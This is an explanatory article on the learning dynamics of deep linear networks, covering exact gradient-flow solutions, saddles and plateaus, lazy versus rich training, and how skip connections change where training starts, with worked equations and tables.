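# Deep linear networks with skip connections as a test bed for theories of learning and generalization

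## What deep linear networks are and why theories are tested on them

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights. In an ordinary network the layer then applies a nonlinear function to each result; the common ReLU function, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network is what remains when one removes that second step:

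f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

Here x is the input, W_1 to W_L are the trained matrices, and L is their number. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so the whole network can compute only what a single layer can. It would not be used in practice to recognise images, but theorists study how it learns. Training adjusts W_1 to W_L separately, and the equations that govern this process are nonlinear but can be solved exactly under suitable conditions. A theory of how networks learn, or of why they perform well on data they were not trained on (generalization), must therefore agree with the exact solutions in these cases.

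### Linear in the input, nonlinear in the weights

The training error, or loss, is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct outputs on a set of examples. The test error is the same average over new inputs. Gradient descent lowers the training error in small steps. At each step, it computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight downhill. As the steps shrink towards zero, the weights trace a smooth curve that obeys a differential equation, and theorists call this limit gradient flow. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, point out that many results about gradient flow also apply to gradient descent with steps of ordinary size, which is why so much of the theory uses gradient flow.

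The smallest deep linear network has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. Suppose the correct output is sx for some positive number s. Doubling x doubles the output, so the network is linear in its input. Doubling both weights multiplies the output by four, so it is not linear in its weights. Up to a constant set by the size of the inputs, the loss is

E(a, b) = ½(s − ab)²

A network with a single weight w has the loss ½(s − w)², a bowl with one lowest point. With two weights a and b, the loss is ½(s − ab)², which is lowest wherever ab = s. For s = 1, these lowest points include (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). On the straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the loss rises from 0 to ½ at the origin. This makes the loss non-convex, because a convex function never rises between two of its lowest points.

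Gradient flow moves the two weights according to

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

At a = b = 0 both rates are zero, so training that starts there never moves. The origin is a saddle point, meaning that the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Along the line a = b the loss is ½(s − a²)², which falls as a moves away from zero, and along a = −b it is ½(s + a²)², which rises.

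Training that begins near the saddle is slow at first. Take s = 1 and a = b = 0.01, and write u for the product ab, the strength the network has learned so far. This product starts at u0 = 0.0001 and grows at a rate of about 0.0002, while a single weight starting from the same value grows at a rate of about 1, some five thousand times faster. In the two-weight network, each weight's speed depends on the size of the other, so two tiny weights barely change at first, then speed each other up as they grow. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this "dynamical feedback". The loss stays almost flat for a long time (a plateau) and then drops suddenly. The single weight closes most of the gap straight away and slows as it nears the target.

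The starting weights matter in other ways too. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, b rises quickly to about 0.1 while a hardly changes, and there is no plateau. This is a small example of lazy training, in which a network fits its task while its internal features barely change. If the weights start exactly opposite, at a = 0.01 and b = −0.01, gradient flow moves to the saddle and stays there.

### Modes, teachers and students

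With wide layers the target is a matrix M instead of a number s, and the singular value decomposition takes the place of the single strength. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Piece number i picks out the part of the input that lies along one direction q_i, multiplies it by a strength s_i (the singular value), and sends it out along another direction p_i. A mode is one such pair of directions together with its strength, and the number of modes with non-zero strength is the rank of the matrix. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, follow training by computing how much of each mode the network has acquired:

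u_i = p_iᵀ (W_L ⋯ W_1) q_i

The network has learned mode i when u_i = s_i. If the starting weights line up with the modes of M and the inputs are white (uncorrelated components with equal variance), each mode trains independently as a small version of the example above.

In most experiments, the researcher chooses M. They fix a map, called the teacher, feed random inputs through it, sometimes add noise to the outputs, and train a second network, the student, on the resulting pairs. This set-up comes from statistical physics. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with the older approach to generalization, which sought worst-case bounds that hold for any data. With a teacher, one can instead calculate the error for a particular kind of data, as the squared gap between teacher and student averaged over all possible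 inputs.

For linear networks that average becomes a short formula. With white inputs the test error is the sum of the squared entries of W_L ⋯ W_1 − M, and when the student's directions match the teacher's it is the sum of (u_i − s_i)² over the modes. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, divide this error by the sum of the s_i², so that a student that always outputs zero scores 1. Noise makes the training and test errors differ. If a mode has true strength 1 but noise in the examples makes it look like 1.2, gradient descent run to the end settles at 1.2, where the training error is zero and the test error, before any rescaling, is 0.04.

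### Early results, 1988 to 1998

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, acknowledged that many people found linear networks uninteresting because they compute only linear functions and their layers can always be multiplied into one. Baldi and Hornik's reason for studying linear networks anyway still applies. Simulations had led several researchers to believe that gradient descent on neural networks does not suffer badly from local minima, which are low points of the error that are not the lowest, but nobody had a mathematical result to support this belief.

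Baldi and Hornik worked out the whole loss surface for a linear network with one hidden layer. The surface has one minimum, up to rescalings that leave the overall map unchanged, like the step from (1, 1) to (2, ½) above. Every other point of zero slope is a saddle. For white inputs, a hidden layer of two units can carry two modes. If the target has four modes of different strengths, there are six ways to choose two of them. The strongest pair is the minimum, and the other five are saddles. Networks that carry one mode or none are also saddles.

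In a short companion paper, *Linear Learning*, Baldi answered the objection that "linear functions do not compute" by taking the architecture as given and studying only what happens during learning. He extended the no-local-minima argument to many layers and warned that the saddles might themselves obstruct gradient descent, since lower saddles have fewer directions leading out. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, later proved that every local minimum is global for any depth and any widths. He also showed that Baldi's worry grows with depth, because networks with more than two weight matrices have saddles with no direction of downward curvature. For example, if we add a third weight c to the two-weight example, the loss near the origin is roughly ½s² − s·abc, which is flat to second order because it varies only through a product of three small weights.

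Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied the path training takes across the loss surface rather than the surface's shape, and his paper is an early example of using linear networks as a test bed. He wanted to know whether test error really falls and then rises during training, as practitioners reported. In small nonlinear networks, he saw this pattern when the network had more hidden units than the task needed, but no meaningful rise when it was the right size. However, nonlinear networks converge extremely slowly when oversized and can get stuck in local minima, and he could not rule out that these effects had shaped the curves. He therefore repeated the experiment with linear networks of two matrices and found the same contrast. He could also explain it there, by solving the gradient flow equations (simplified for a large training set) in closed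 form. Partway through training, the weights belonging to the surplus units are still small, so the network has not yet fitted the noise that they will eventually carry. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, then gave a solution that follows each mode through time, and most current work builds on theirs.

### Skip connections

By 2015 engineers could train networks with tens of layers, but adding more layers made them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The 56-layer network had the higher error even on its own training images. Overfitting cannot explain that, because an overfitted network does well on its training set. The 56-layer network could have matched the 20-layer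 one exactly by copying its layers and having the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent was not finding such a solution.

Their remedy was the skip connection, a path that carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output:

output = x + F(x)

The trained part F only has to learn a correction to x. If a block does best by returning x unchanged, training only has to push F to zero. The skip path has no weights, so a network with skip connections and a plain network can have the same size and require the same amount of computation, and any difference in performance then comes from the skip.

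| Layers | Plain network | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

*Share of validation images misclassified on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, as He and colleagues measured it.*

At 18 layers the skip made almost no difference. At 34 layers, the extra depth improved the network with the skip, whereas it had made the network without it worse. The team went on to 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. Related shortcuts already existed, including those in highway networks from the same year, which used trainable gates to control how much of the signal took the shortcut. The design has since spread well beyond images. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, for example, Gopalani and Hu (2025) train a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a skip around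 each of its two blocks.

He and colleagues did not know why the plain networks failed. They thought the usual explanation, vanishing gradients, was unlikely because they had checked that the gradients were of healthy size. They guessed that very deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, and left the question for future work.

The linear counterpart replaces F with a matrix:

f(x) = (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A_1) x

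where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and A is the trained part of each layer. This is a linear residual network. Any matrix W equals I + A for some A, so with one-layer blocks and square matrices the skip adds no new maps. It changes where training begins: small starting values of A put every layer near the identity, whereas small starting values of W put it near zero, close to the saddle. There is a catch. He and colleagues used blocks of two or three layers and saw no advantage from a skip around a single layer, so the simplest linear residual network is not quite the design that worked in practice.

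### What makes a good test bed

Linear networks are well suited to studying the puzzle that He and colleagues left, because it concerns training rather than what a network can compute. If a linear network's layers are wide enough, adding more of them doesn't let it compute anything new, so when a deeper network does worse than a shallower one, the cause must be training.

Deep linear networks also have practical advantages. The researcher chooses the teacher, so what the student should learn is known, and test error can be calculated from a formula instead of estimated from held-out data. The training equations can be solved. In the two-weight example, a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow, which leaves one equation in one unknown. The researcher can also change depth, the starting size of the weights, noise or the strengths of the modes one at a time. This control comes from the teacher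 as much as from linearity. For example, *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) uses a nonlinear teacher with three weight matrices and copies the first and last into the student, so only the middle one has to be learned.

Results about linear networks matter because real networks behave like them in some ways. Corlouer and colleagues trained a linear network of depth six on a teacher with five modes. The loss fell in separate drops, one per mode, strongest first, under both plain gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from small random batches of data and made each drop take longer. Nonlinear networks show similar plateaus. Goldt and colleagues describe one that ends when each hidden unit of the student specialises in a single unit of the teacher. Gopalani and Hu found one in small transformers learning sums. The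 loss barely moved for about a hundred steps while the network gradually learned which inputs to attend to, and then it fell sharply. Small starting weights also matter in both kinds of network, though their effect is less exact in nonlinear ones. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) credits small starting weights with much of the staged learning in deep networks, and describes the time needed to leave the first saddle as worked out for linear networks but unclear for deep nonlinear ones.

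A network can produce a curve like a linear network's for a different reason. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) describes a plateau and sudden drop of this kind in a neural network that physicists fitted to data on the structure of the proton. The physicists argue that their network behaves as a linear model throughout the plateau, but that the drop comes when its hidden layers saturate and the linear description stops applying. Linear networks are still useful for showing that nonlinearity is not necessary for a behaviour, because any behaviour that remains after every nonlinear function is removed does not depend on one. Nam and colleagues base much of their case for solving such models first on this kind of inference, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the linear network's role to that of the harmonic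 oscillator in physics.

The largest loss from using a linear network is that it can compute only linear functions. It cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", for example, because if it outputs 1 for each input alone, it must output 2 for both together instead of 0. Adding depth or data does not change this. Linear networks therefore cannot explain why deep networks can represent complicated functions compactly, or how those networks build features that respond to some inputs and ignore others.

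Some conclusions about generalization may also not carry over to nonlinear networks. Goldt and colleagues found that, with the same training algorithm, the effect of extra hidden units on the final test error depended on the activation function and which layers they trained. The exact solutions require conditions unrelated to linearity, such as white inputs and specially arranged starting weights, so when a linear prediction fails on a real network, the missing nonlinearity may not be the cause.

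## Solving the training of a plain deep linear network

Saxe and colleagues solved the training of a deep linear network by choosing starting weights that split the matrix equations into separate equations, one per mode. Their derivation assumes white inputs, starting weights that line up with the task, layers of equal size, and gradient flow. Most later exact solutions relax one of these assumptions.

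### From the loss to one equation per mode

The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples:

E = ½ ⟨‖y − W_L ⋯ W_1 x‖²⟩

With white inputs, the data affect training only through the matrix M = ⟨y xᵀ⟩, the correlation between outputs and inputs. If a noiseless teacher generated the outputs, M is the teacher's matrix. Gradient flow changes layer l at the rate

dW_l/dt = (W_L ⋯ W_{l+1})ᵀ (M − W_L ⋯ W_1) (W_{l−1} ⋯ W_1)ᵀ

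The middle bracket is the remaining error, and the outer two together contain every layer except layer l. One unit of t is the learning time constant, which is 1/η steps of gradient descent at learning rate η, or 100 steps at η = 0.01.

Now choose an aligned start. The first layer sends the input direction q_i of each mode to a hidden direction of its own and multiplies it by a number a_1. The second layer sends that hidden direction to one in the next layer and multiplies by a_2, and so on until the last layer delivers the output direction p_i. The hidden directions of different modes are perpendicular. The update to each layer then has the same form as the layer itself, so the weights stay aligned throughout training and the modes never interact. Each mode comes down to L numbers:

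da_l/dt = (s − u) × (the product of the other a's), where u = a_1 a_2 ⋯ a_L

If the start is also balanced, all L numbers begin at the same value a and remain equal, so da/dt = a^(L−1) (s − u). Since u = a^L, the chain rule gives du/dt = L a^(L−1) da/dt = L a^(2L−2) (s − u). Substituting a = u^(1/L) gives the one-mode equation:

du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u)

The factor (s − u) slows learning near the target, as in any regression. The factor L u^(2−2/L) comes from the other layers and is close to zero while the mode is weak. With a single layer, this factor equals 1, so every mode covers half the distance to its target in 0.69 units of time, regardless of its strength.

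### The S-shaped curve of a two-layer network

For L = 2 the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − u), the logistic equation that biologists use for a population with limited resources. Separating the variables and integrating from u0 gives

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u0)

At first u grows exponentially, as u0 e^(2st), but it starts so small that the loss hardly changes. It reaches s/2 at t = ln(s/u0 − 1) / (2s) and then levels off at s. For two modes with s = 3 and s = 1.5, both starting at u0 = 0.0001, the stronger reaches half its final value at t = 1.72 and the weaker at t = 3.21.

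| Time | Strength of the s = 3 mode | Strength of the s = 1.5 mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5.62 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 5.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.009 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.04 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 2.97 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

At time 2, the strong mode is 84% learned and the weak mode is 3% learned. The network therefore learns the modes in stages, starting with the strongest, although the training procedure does not specify an order.

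The stages become more distinct as the starting weights shrink. Dividing u0 by 100 delays the strong mode by 0.77 time units and the weak one by 1.54, but each mode still takes 2.2/s to climb from 10% to 90% of its target. Modes of nearly equal strength overlap unless the starting weights are extremely small. Nam and colleagues point out that learning in stages requires time scales different enough that the fast modes finish before the slow ones start to grow noticeably.

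### What depth does

With more than two layers, the exponent 2 − 2/L exceeds 1. A mode's percentage growth rate then rises as the mode gets stronger, so learning is extremely slow at first and speeds up sharply later. During the plateau s − u is almost equal to s, so the one-mode equation is easy to integrate. If every layer starts at a0, the plateau lasts roughly

1 / ((L − 2) s a0^(L−2))

For s = 3 and a0 = 0.1, a two-layer network reaches half strength at time 0.95, a three-layer network at about 3, and a four-layer network at about 17. Each layer after that multiplies this time by roughly seven to nine, and with ten layers the plateau lasts about 4 million time units. Gradient descent is stable near the solution only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature there, which is L s^(2−2/L). With ten layers the curvature is about 72, so the learning rate must stay under 0.028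 and the plateau takes at least 150 million steps.

The plateau is long because of the small initial size of each layer combined with the depth. If the ten layers start at 0.4, which makes u0 about 0.0001 as in the two-layer example, the plateau shrinks to around 66 time units. If they start at 1, as they would with a skip connection and a small trained part, the plateau disappears.

Saxe and colleagues found that if u0 stays fixed as depth L grows, learning in continuous time speeds up in proportion to L, but the largest stable learning rate falls in proportion to 1/L. The two effects cancel, so a very deep network needs only a limited number of extra steps compared with a shallow one, a delay proportional to s/u0. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with networks of 2 to 99 trained layers and an aligned start at u0 = 0.001. For each depth they tried twenty learning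 rates and kept the fastest. The number of steps levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/L. This is consistent with the 4-million-unit plateau, because fixing u0 at 0.001 in a network of 99 layers means starting every layer at 0.93.

### How closely simulations follow the formula

Real training does not start from aligned weights, so Saxe and colleagues compared the two-layer formula with networks trained from small random weights. Their task had 32 items, each with 1,000 features, placed at the ends of a branching tree so that items on nearby branches shared more features. They trained one linear network and one with a tanh nonlinearity, which flattens large values, and tracked seven modes of different strengths.

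The predicted S-curves were a reasonable approximation for both networks. The main discrepancy was that the networks reached half strength later than the formula predicted, a delay the team measured over 100 random starts. Modes that begin by sharing hidden units slowed learning because they compete until training separates them, and in the tanh network the nonlinearity slowed it further. The team warned that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depended on the task.

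The formula works from random weights because the weights align during the plateau. While the network's output is tiny, the remaining error is almost exactly M, and the two-layer equations become linear, with dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀM and dW_2/dt = M W_1ᵀ. The part of the starting weights in which the two layers match on mode i grows as e^(s_i t), and the part in which they differ shrinks at the same rate. By the time a mode is strong enough to affect the loss, the layers mostly match on it. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) solved this alignment phase exactly for a class of balanced starting weights, which explains why the simpler formula had worked without using their details.

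If the initial random weights are large, the loss falls before the layers have time to align. Plotting the overlaps p_iᵀ W_L ⋯ W_1 q_j for different modes i and j in a simulation shows this. These overlaps are zero in the aligned solution and shrink early in training when the initial weights are small. With large initial weights, they remain sizeable while the loss falls, and the individual mode strengths do not follow S-curves.

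### The balance law, and lazy and rich training

The two-weight network keeps a² − b² constant because a·da/dt and b·db/dt both equal ab(s − ab). The matrix version, for any two neighbouring layers, is that

W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1} − W_l W_lᵀ

stays constant under gradient flow. It follows from a symmetry: multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The law does not depend on white inputs or squared error. As Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, it holds for any dataset and any loss that depends on the weights only through their product.

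The conserved difference controls how fast a mode can start. In a two-layer network, write λ for the squared weight of the second layer minus that of the first. The product u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u), and (a² + b²)² = λ² + 4u², so

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

When λ = 0 this is the logistic equation. When |λ| is much larger than the strengths to be learned, the square root is nearly constant, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate |λ|. Changing λ in the earlier example, with u0 still at 0.0001, gives these times to half strength:

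| λ | s = 3 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 3.21 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At λ = 100 training is lazy, as in the earlier example that started from weights of 10 and 0. At λ = 0 training is rich, and both weights for the stronger mode grow from 0.01 to 1.73. When a simulation has an imbalance that the one-mode equation leaves out, the plateau is missing and the modes rise together.

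A nonzero λ also lets a network reverse the sign of a mode it has already learned. Suppose a balanced network has learned a mode at strength −3 and then has to learn +3. It stops at the saddle u = 0, where its speed is zero. With λ ≠ 0, it passes through zero at speed |λ|s. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) proved that this kind of reversal succeeds for any nonzero λ. In its simulations, balanced networks did get past the saddle, but very slowly and only because of rounding errors.

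The overall size of the starting weights matters as well. Networks that start with large balanced weights skip the plateau and their loss falls exponentially, which makes them look lazy. Braun and colleagues found that their final internal features are nevertheless rich. If W_1W_1ᵀ = W_2ᵀW_2 and W_2W_1 = M, then (W_1ᵀW_1)² = MᵀM, so the first layer must end up organised by the modes of M, however large it was at the start. They trained networks on a small task about living things grouped into animals and plants, with fish and birds among the animals. Networks with small random weights learned slowly, in steps, and their hidden layer came to reflect the grouping. Networks with large random weights learned quickly, but their hidden layer did not reflect the grouping. Networks with large balanced weights learned quickly and their hidden layer did reflect it. A smooth exponential loss curve is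 therefore weak evidence of lazy training, and one has to look at the hidden layer too.

### Exact solutions for other starting weights

The one-mode solution covers only aligned starts. For two layers, Fukumizu's earlier work offers a way around this: follow products of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Stack W_1ᵀ on top of W_2 and multiply the result by its own transpose. This gives a matrix K whose blocks are W_1ᵀW_1, W_2W_1 and its transpose, and W_2W_2ᵀ. If the layers are balanced and the inputs white, K obeys

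dK/dt = FK + KF − K²

where F is a fixed matrix with M and Mᵀ in its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. It is the matrix counterpart of du/dt = 2su − 2u², with a growth term and a saturation term, and it also has a closed solution.

Braun and colleagues rewrote that solution so that computers can evaluate it reliably and extended it to inputs and outputs of different sizes. They checked it against 50 simulated networks with random shapes and data. As they reduced the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.0005, the gap between predicted and simulated loss shrank, which is expected if the finite step size causes the gap. Their solution requires balanced layers, a starting map of full rank and a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output.

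Dominé and colleagues then replaced exact balance with the condition W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ = λI, which gives every hidden direction the same imbalance. Their solution covers the whole range from rich (λ = 0) to lazy (large |λ|) training. At large |λ|, the layer with larger weights keeps features unrelated to the task, but the layer with smaller weights, whose changes hardly affect the speed of learning, still takes on the task's structure. The imbalance also makes the trained network less robust to noise in its weights. If the input and output have the same size, random noise raises the loss by an amount that grows with the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of √(4s² + λ²) over modes of strength s. For modes of strength 3 and 1.5, that sum is 9 when λ = 0 and about 22 when λ = 10.

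Common random initialisations satisfy this condition on average, and Dominé and colleagues show that each entry of the difference matrix converges to its average as the layers widen. For a network with 160 inputs, 80 hidden units and 120 outputs under LeCun initialisation, a standard scheme that scales the random weights to the layer's input size, the average λ is 0.5. When all the widths grow in proportion, however, the eigenvalues of the matrix do not converge this way, so individual directions can still start with quite different imbalances.

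The sign of the imbalance λ matters too. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a network with one hidden unit and one output, f(x) = a wᵀx, where training must set both the direction and the size of the vector w. If a is much larger than w, the vector turns quickly towards the target direction and training is lazy. If w is much larger than a, training has two phases. First a adjusts to give the best fit available in w's current direction. Then w turns, at a speed proportional to 1/|λ|. For a target of strength 1 and λ = −100, the first phase takes about 0.01 units of time. If w starts nearly perpendicular to the target, with a cosine of 0.1, turning it to a cosine of 0.9 takes about 300. Kunin and colleagues call this delayed rich training. In a simulation, the loss drops at once, stalls above zero and falls again much later, so the stall is easy to mistake for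 the end of learning.

Kunin and colleagues found the same behaviour in wider networks, where the imbalance that causes the delay depends on the network's shape. A network that narrows from input to output is lazy when its second layer has much larger weights than its first, and delayed when its first layer has much larger weights. The reverse is true for a network that widens. They conclude that, in linear networks, only balanced initializations lead to fast feature learning.

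Marcotte and colleagues recently asked when the overall map W_L ⋯ W_1 follows its own equation, without tracking the individual layers. They proved that a relaxed form of the balance condition on the initial weights is sufficient at any depth, and that it is also necessary for two layers in certain configurations. From other initial weights, two networks can compute the same map and share the same conserved quantities, yet learn at different speeds.

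Another approach averages over random starts. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, write the expected loss as a power series in time, compute its terms with diagrams like those of particle physics, and sum the series in the limit of large networks. They completely solve a two-layer model in which the second layer is the transpose of the first and the target is the identity matrix. This model has no lazy limit of the usual kind. When the random weights are large, most of the training shrinks them, as if the target were zero. The solution needs no aligned start, but it does not describe modes learned in stages, because the target's modes have equal strength.

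### When the inputs, step size or loss differ

**Inputs that are not white.** Suppose the inputs vary by different amounts along different directions, but those directions are the q_i of the task. Saxe and colleagues showed that the modes still train independently. Each mode's speed is multiplied by the input variance v along its direction:

du/dt = L v u^(2−2/L) (s − u)

The modes can then be learned in a different order than with white inputs. If v is 4 for the mode with s = 1.5 and 1 for the mode with s = 3, the weaker mode reaches half strength at 0.80, ahead of the stronger one at 1.72. Real data can come close to having input correlations that are diagonal in the directions of the task's modes, as the team found for MNIST. If the directions do not match, the modes mix. The overlaps between different modes start at zero, become nonzero during training and return to zero at the end, and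 the one-mode equation no longer holds.

In a deep network, the curvature is tiny near the origin and large near the solution. A learning rate above the stability limit can therefore seem fine throughout the plateau, with the loss oscillating or diverging only when the network starts to learn the strongest mode. Smaller steps still break the balance law slightly. In the two-weight network, one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(s − ab)². With η = 0.01 and an error of 3, a² − b² shrinks by 0.09% per step. Plotting a² − b² during training is an easy way to check the step size, since the curve should be nearly flat.

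**Noise in the gradient.** *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a study of learning in ReLU networks, notes that stochastic gradient descent follows the same path as full-batch training when the learning rate is small. At larger rates the paths differ, which fits the longer drops that stochastic training produced in the depth-six network of the previous section. Noise can also move a network from lazy to rich training. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues add fresh random errors to the correct outputs at every step, so the error never reaches zero and the imbalance keeps shrinking. Their wide network is lazy at first because its first-layer weights start large and its second-layer weights start small. They prove that the first-layer weights shrink until the network leaves the lazy regime. This takes a number of steps proportional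 to 1/(η²σ²), where σ is the size of the noise, so halving the noise makes it take four times as long.

Many training procedures also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size, with a coefficient γ. The layer equation becomes da/dt = a^(L−1) (s − u) − γa. With two layers, a weak mode still grows from a small balanced start as long as s exceeds γ. With three or more layers, the decay term is the larger one whenever a is small enough, so the weights shrink. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin et al., 2022) showed that weight decay can create bad minima at zero in networks with more than one hidden layer. In the ten-layer example, which starts at 0.1 per layer with s = 3, any γ above 3 × 10⁻⁸ makes the weights shrink from the start. The loss curve then looks like an ordinary long plateau, but further training will not end it.

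## Adding skip connections: what changes in training

The ten-layer plain network from the previous section trains without a plateau when every layer starts at 1, and a skip around each layer provides that start. In a linear network with one-layer blocks, this better start is the skip's only effect. A skip around two layers has a different effect because it leaves a saddle at the start.

### One-layer blocks as a change of variables

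A linear network with L square layers and a skip around each computes (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A_1)x. With W_l = I + A_l, this network and the plain network W_L ⋯ W_1x can compute the same maps. Since W_l and A_l differ by a constant matrix, the loss has the same gradient with respect to either. Gradient flow therefore gives dA_l/dt = dW_l/dt, so the layer equation of the previous section still holds. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (Wu, Wang and Ma, 2019) uses this equality to treat identity layers in a plain network as residual layers with A_l = 0.

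The equality does not require white inputs, squared error or small steps. It also holds with random batches, momentum and Adam (a common optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight), since these methods use only the gradients. The right control for a one-layer skip is therefore a plain network that starts at W_l = I + A_l, with the same random A_l as the skip network. The two loss curves should coincide up to rounding error. An experiment that starts the skip network with small A and the plain network with small W compares two starting points of the same network.

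Weight decay breaks the equality because it pulls each layer towards zero in the plain network, by subtracting γW_l, but towards the identity in the residual network, by subtracting γA_l = γ(W_l − I). In the ten-layer example, a decay coefficient above 3 × 10⁻⁸ trapped the plain network at zero, whereas in a residual network with A = 0 the decay term is zero at the start. The two penalties also favour different final solutions. A control run must either switch decay off or decay the plain network's layers towards I.

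Nar and Sastry (2018), in *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning*, found that the identity start also lets gradient descent use larger steps. In the two-weight network with s = 1, the curvature at a solution is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so gradient descent can settle at the second solution only with steps about fifty times smaller. Nar and Sastry proved that for symmetric targets with no negative eigenvalues, the identity start leads to the solution where all layers are equal, and that it converges with steps up to about half the largest size any solution allows. They offered this as an explanation for the success of deep residual networks, but it covers one-layer blocks, and He and colleagues saw no advantage from those.

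### Orhan and Pitkow's analysis

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, added skips to the two-layer mode equations that Saxe and colleagues had derived. Let g_i = A_1 q_i be the hidden vector that the trained part of the first layer produces from input direction q_i. Let h_i = A_2ᵀ p_i be the hidden vector that the trained part of the second layer converts into output direction p_i. The skips add q_i and p_i to these vectors. With two modes, the first one follows

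dg_1/dt = [s_1 − (g_1 + q_1)·(h_1 + p_1)] (h_1 + p_1) − [(g_1 + q_1)·(h_2 + p_2)] (h_2 + p_2)

and the equations for g_2, h_1 and h_2 have the same form. Deleting every p and q outside the brackets' s_i gives back the plain network. The first term makes the two layers cooperate on mode 1. The second makes the modes compete for hidden directions.

If the trained parts start at zero, mode i starts with strength p_i·q_i, the cosine of the angle between its input and output directions. For a symmetric target with positive eigenvalues, p_i = q_i, so every mode starts at strength 1 and the modes do not interact. For most other targets, the identity is not aligned with the target's modes, so the modes interact during training.

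Orhan and Pitkow simulated the favourable case, with p_i = q_i, strengths 3 and 1.5, and two hidden units. From random weights of size 0.0001, the residual network converged much faster than the plain one. To see whether initial size alone explained the gap, they also compared the networks with all hidden vectors starting at length 1, and the residual network was still faster. They attributed this to the cooperative and competitive terms, which are perpendicular in the residual network and can cancel in the plain one.

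The two networks in that second run still start differently. The plain network's vectors for both modes begin along the same diagonal direction, while the skips give the two modes perpendicular directions. If the second layer's vectors also begin along the diagonal, the plain network's two hidden units start out identical and gradient flow keeps them that way, so the network can learn only the stronger mode. A plain network whose two modes begin along perpendicular hidden directions, as they do when the weights start at the identity, follows the residual network's path exactly.

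The loss surface shows the same shift. For a single mode and two layers, the residual loss is

½(s − (1 + a)(1 + b))²

where a and b are now the trained parts. The saddle that sat at (0, 0) in the plain network sits at (−1, −1), so training from small values no longer begins next to it. Orhan and Pitkow also looked at singularities, the sets of weights where some changes have no effect on the loss. One kind arises when two hidden units have identical weights, so that only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Another arises when all of a unit's incoming weights are zero, which makes its outgoing weights irrelevant. In the linear residual network both kinds survive, at locations displaced by the skip vectors. Orhan and Pitkow concluded that better initialization entirely explains the benefit of skips in linear networks, and they argued from separate experiments that nonlinear networks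 are different.

They also simulated a deeper network, with nine weight matrices between ten layers of units. By the end of the simulation, the residual network had reached its target but the plain network had not. A third design, called hyper-residual, adds skips from all earlier layers and was faster still. In their linear model, this design replaces I + A_l with l·I + A_l, which amounts to starting a plain network from larger weights. With nine layers and small trained parts, the starting strength is 1 × 2 × ⋯ × 9 = 362,880. Gradient flow reduces this strength very quickly, but ordinary gradient descent would need steps of about 10⁻¹¹ or smaller to stay stable, so the speed-up applies only in continuous time.

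### How the identity start learns

When the target is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, the one-mode equation still applies, but u0 is 1 instead of a tiny number. For two layers, the time to get within 1% of the target is as follows.

| Target strength s | Plain network, u0 = 0.0001 | Identity start, u0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 4.74 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

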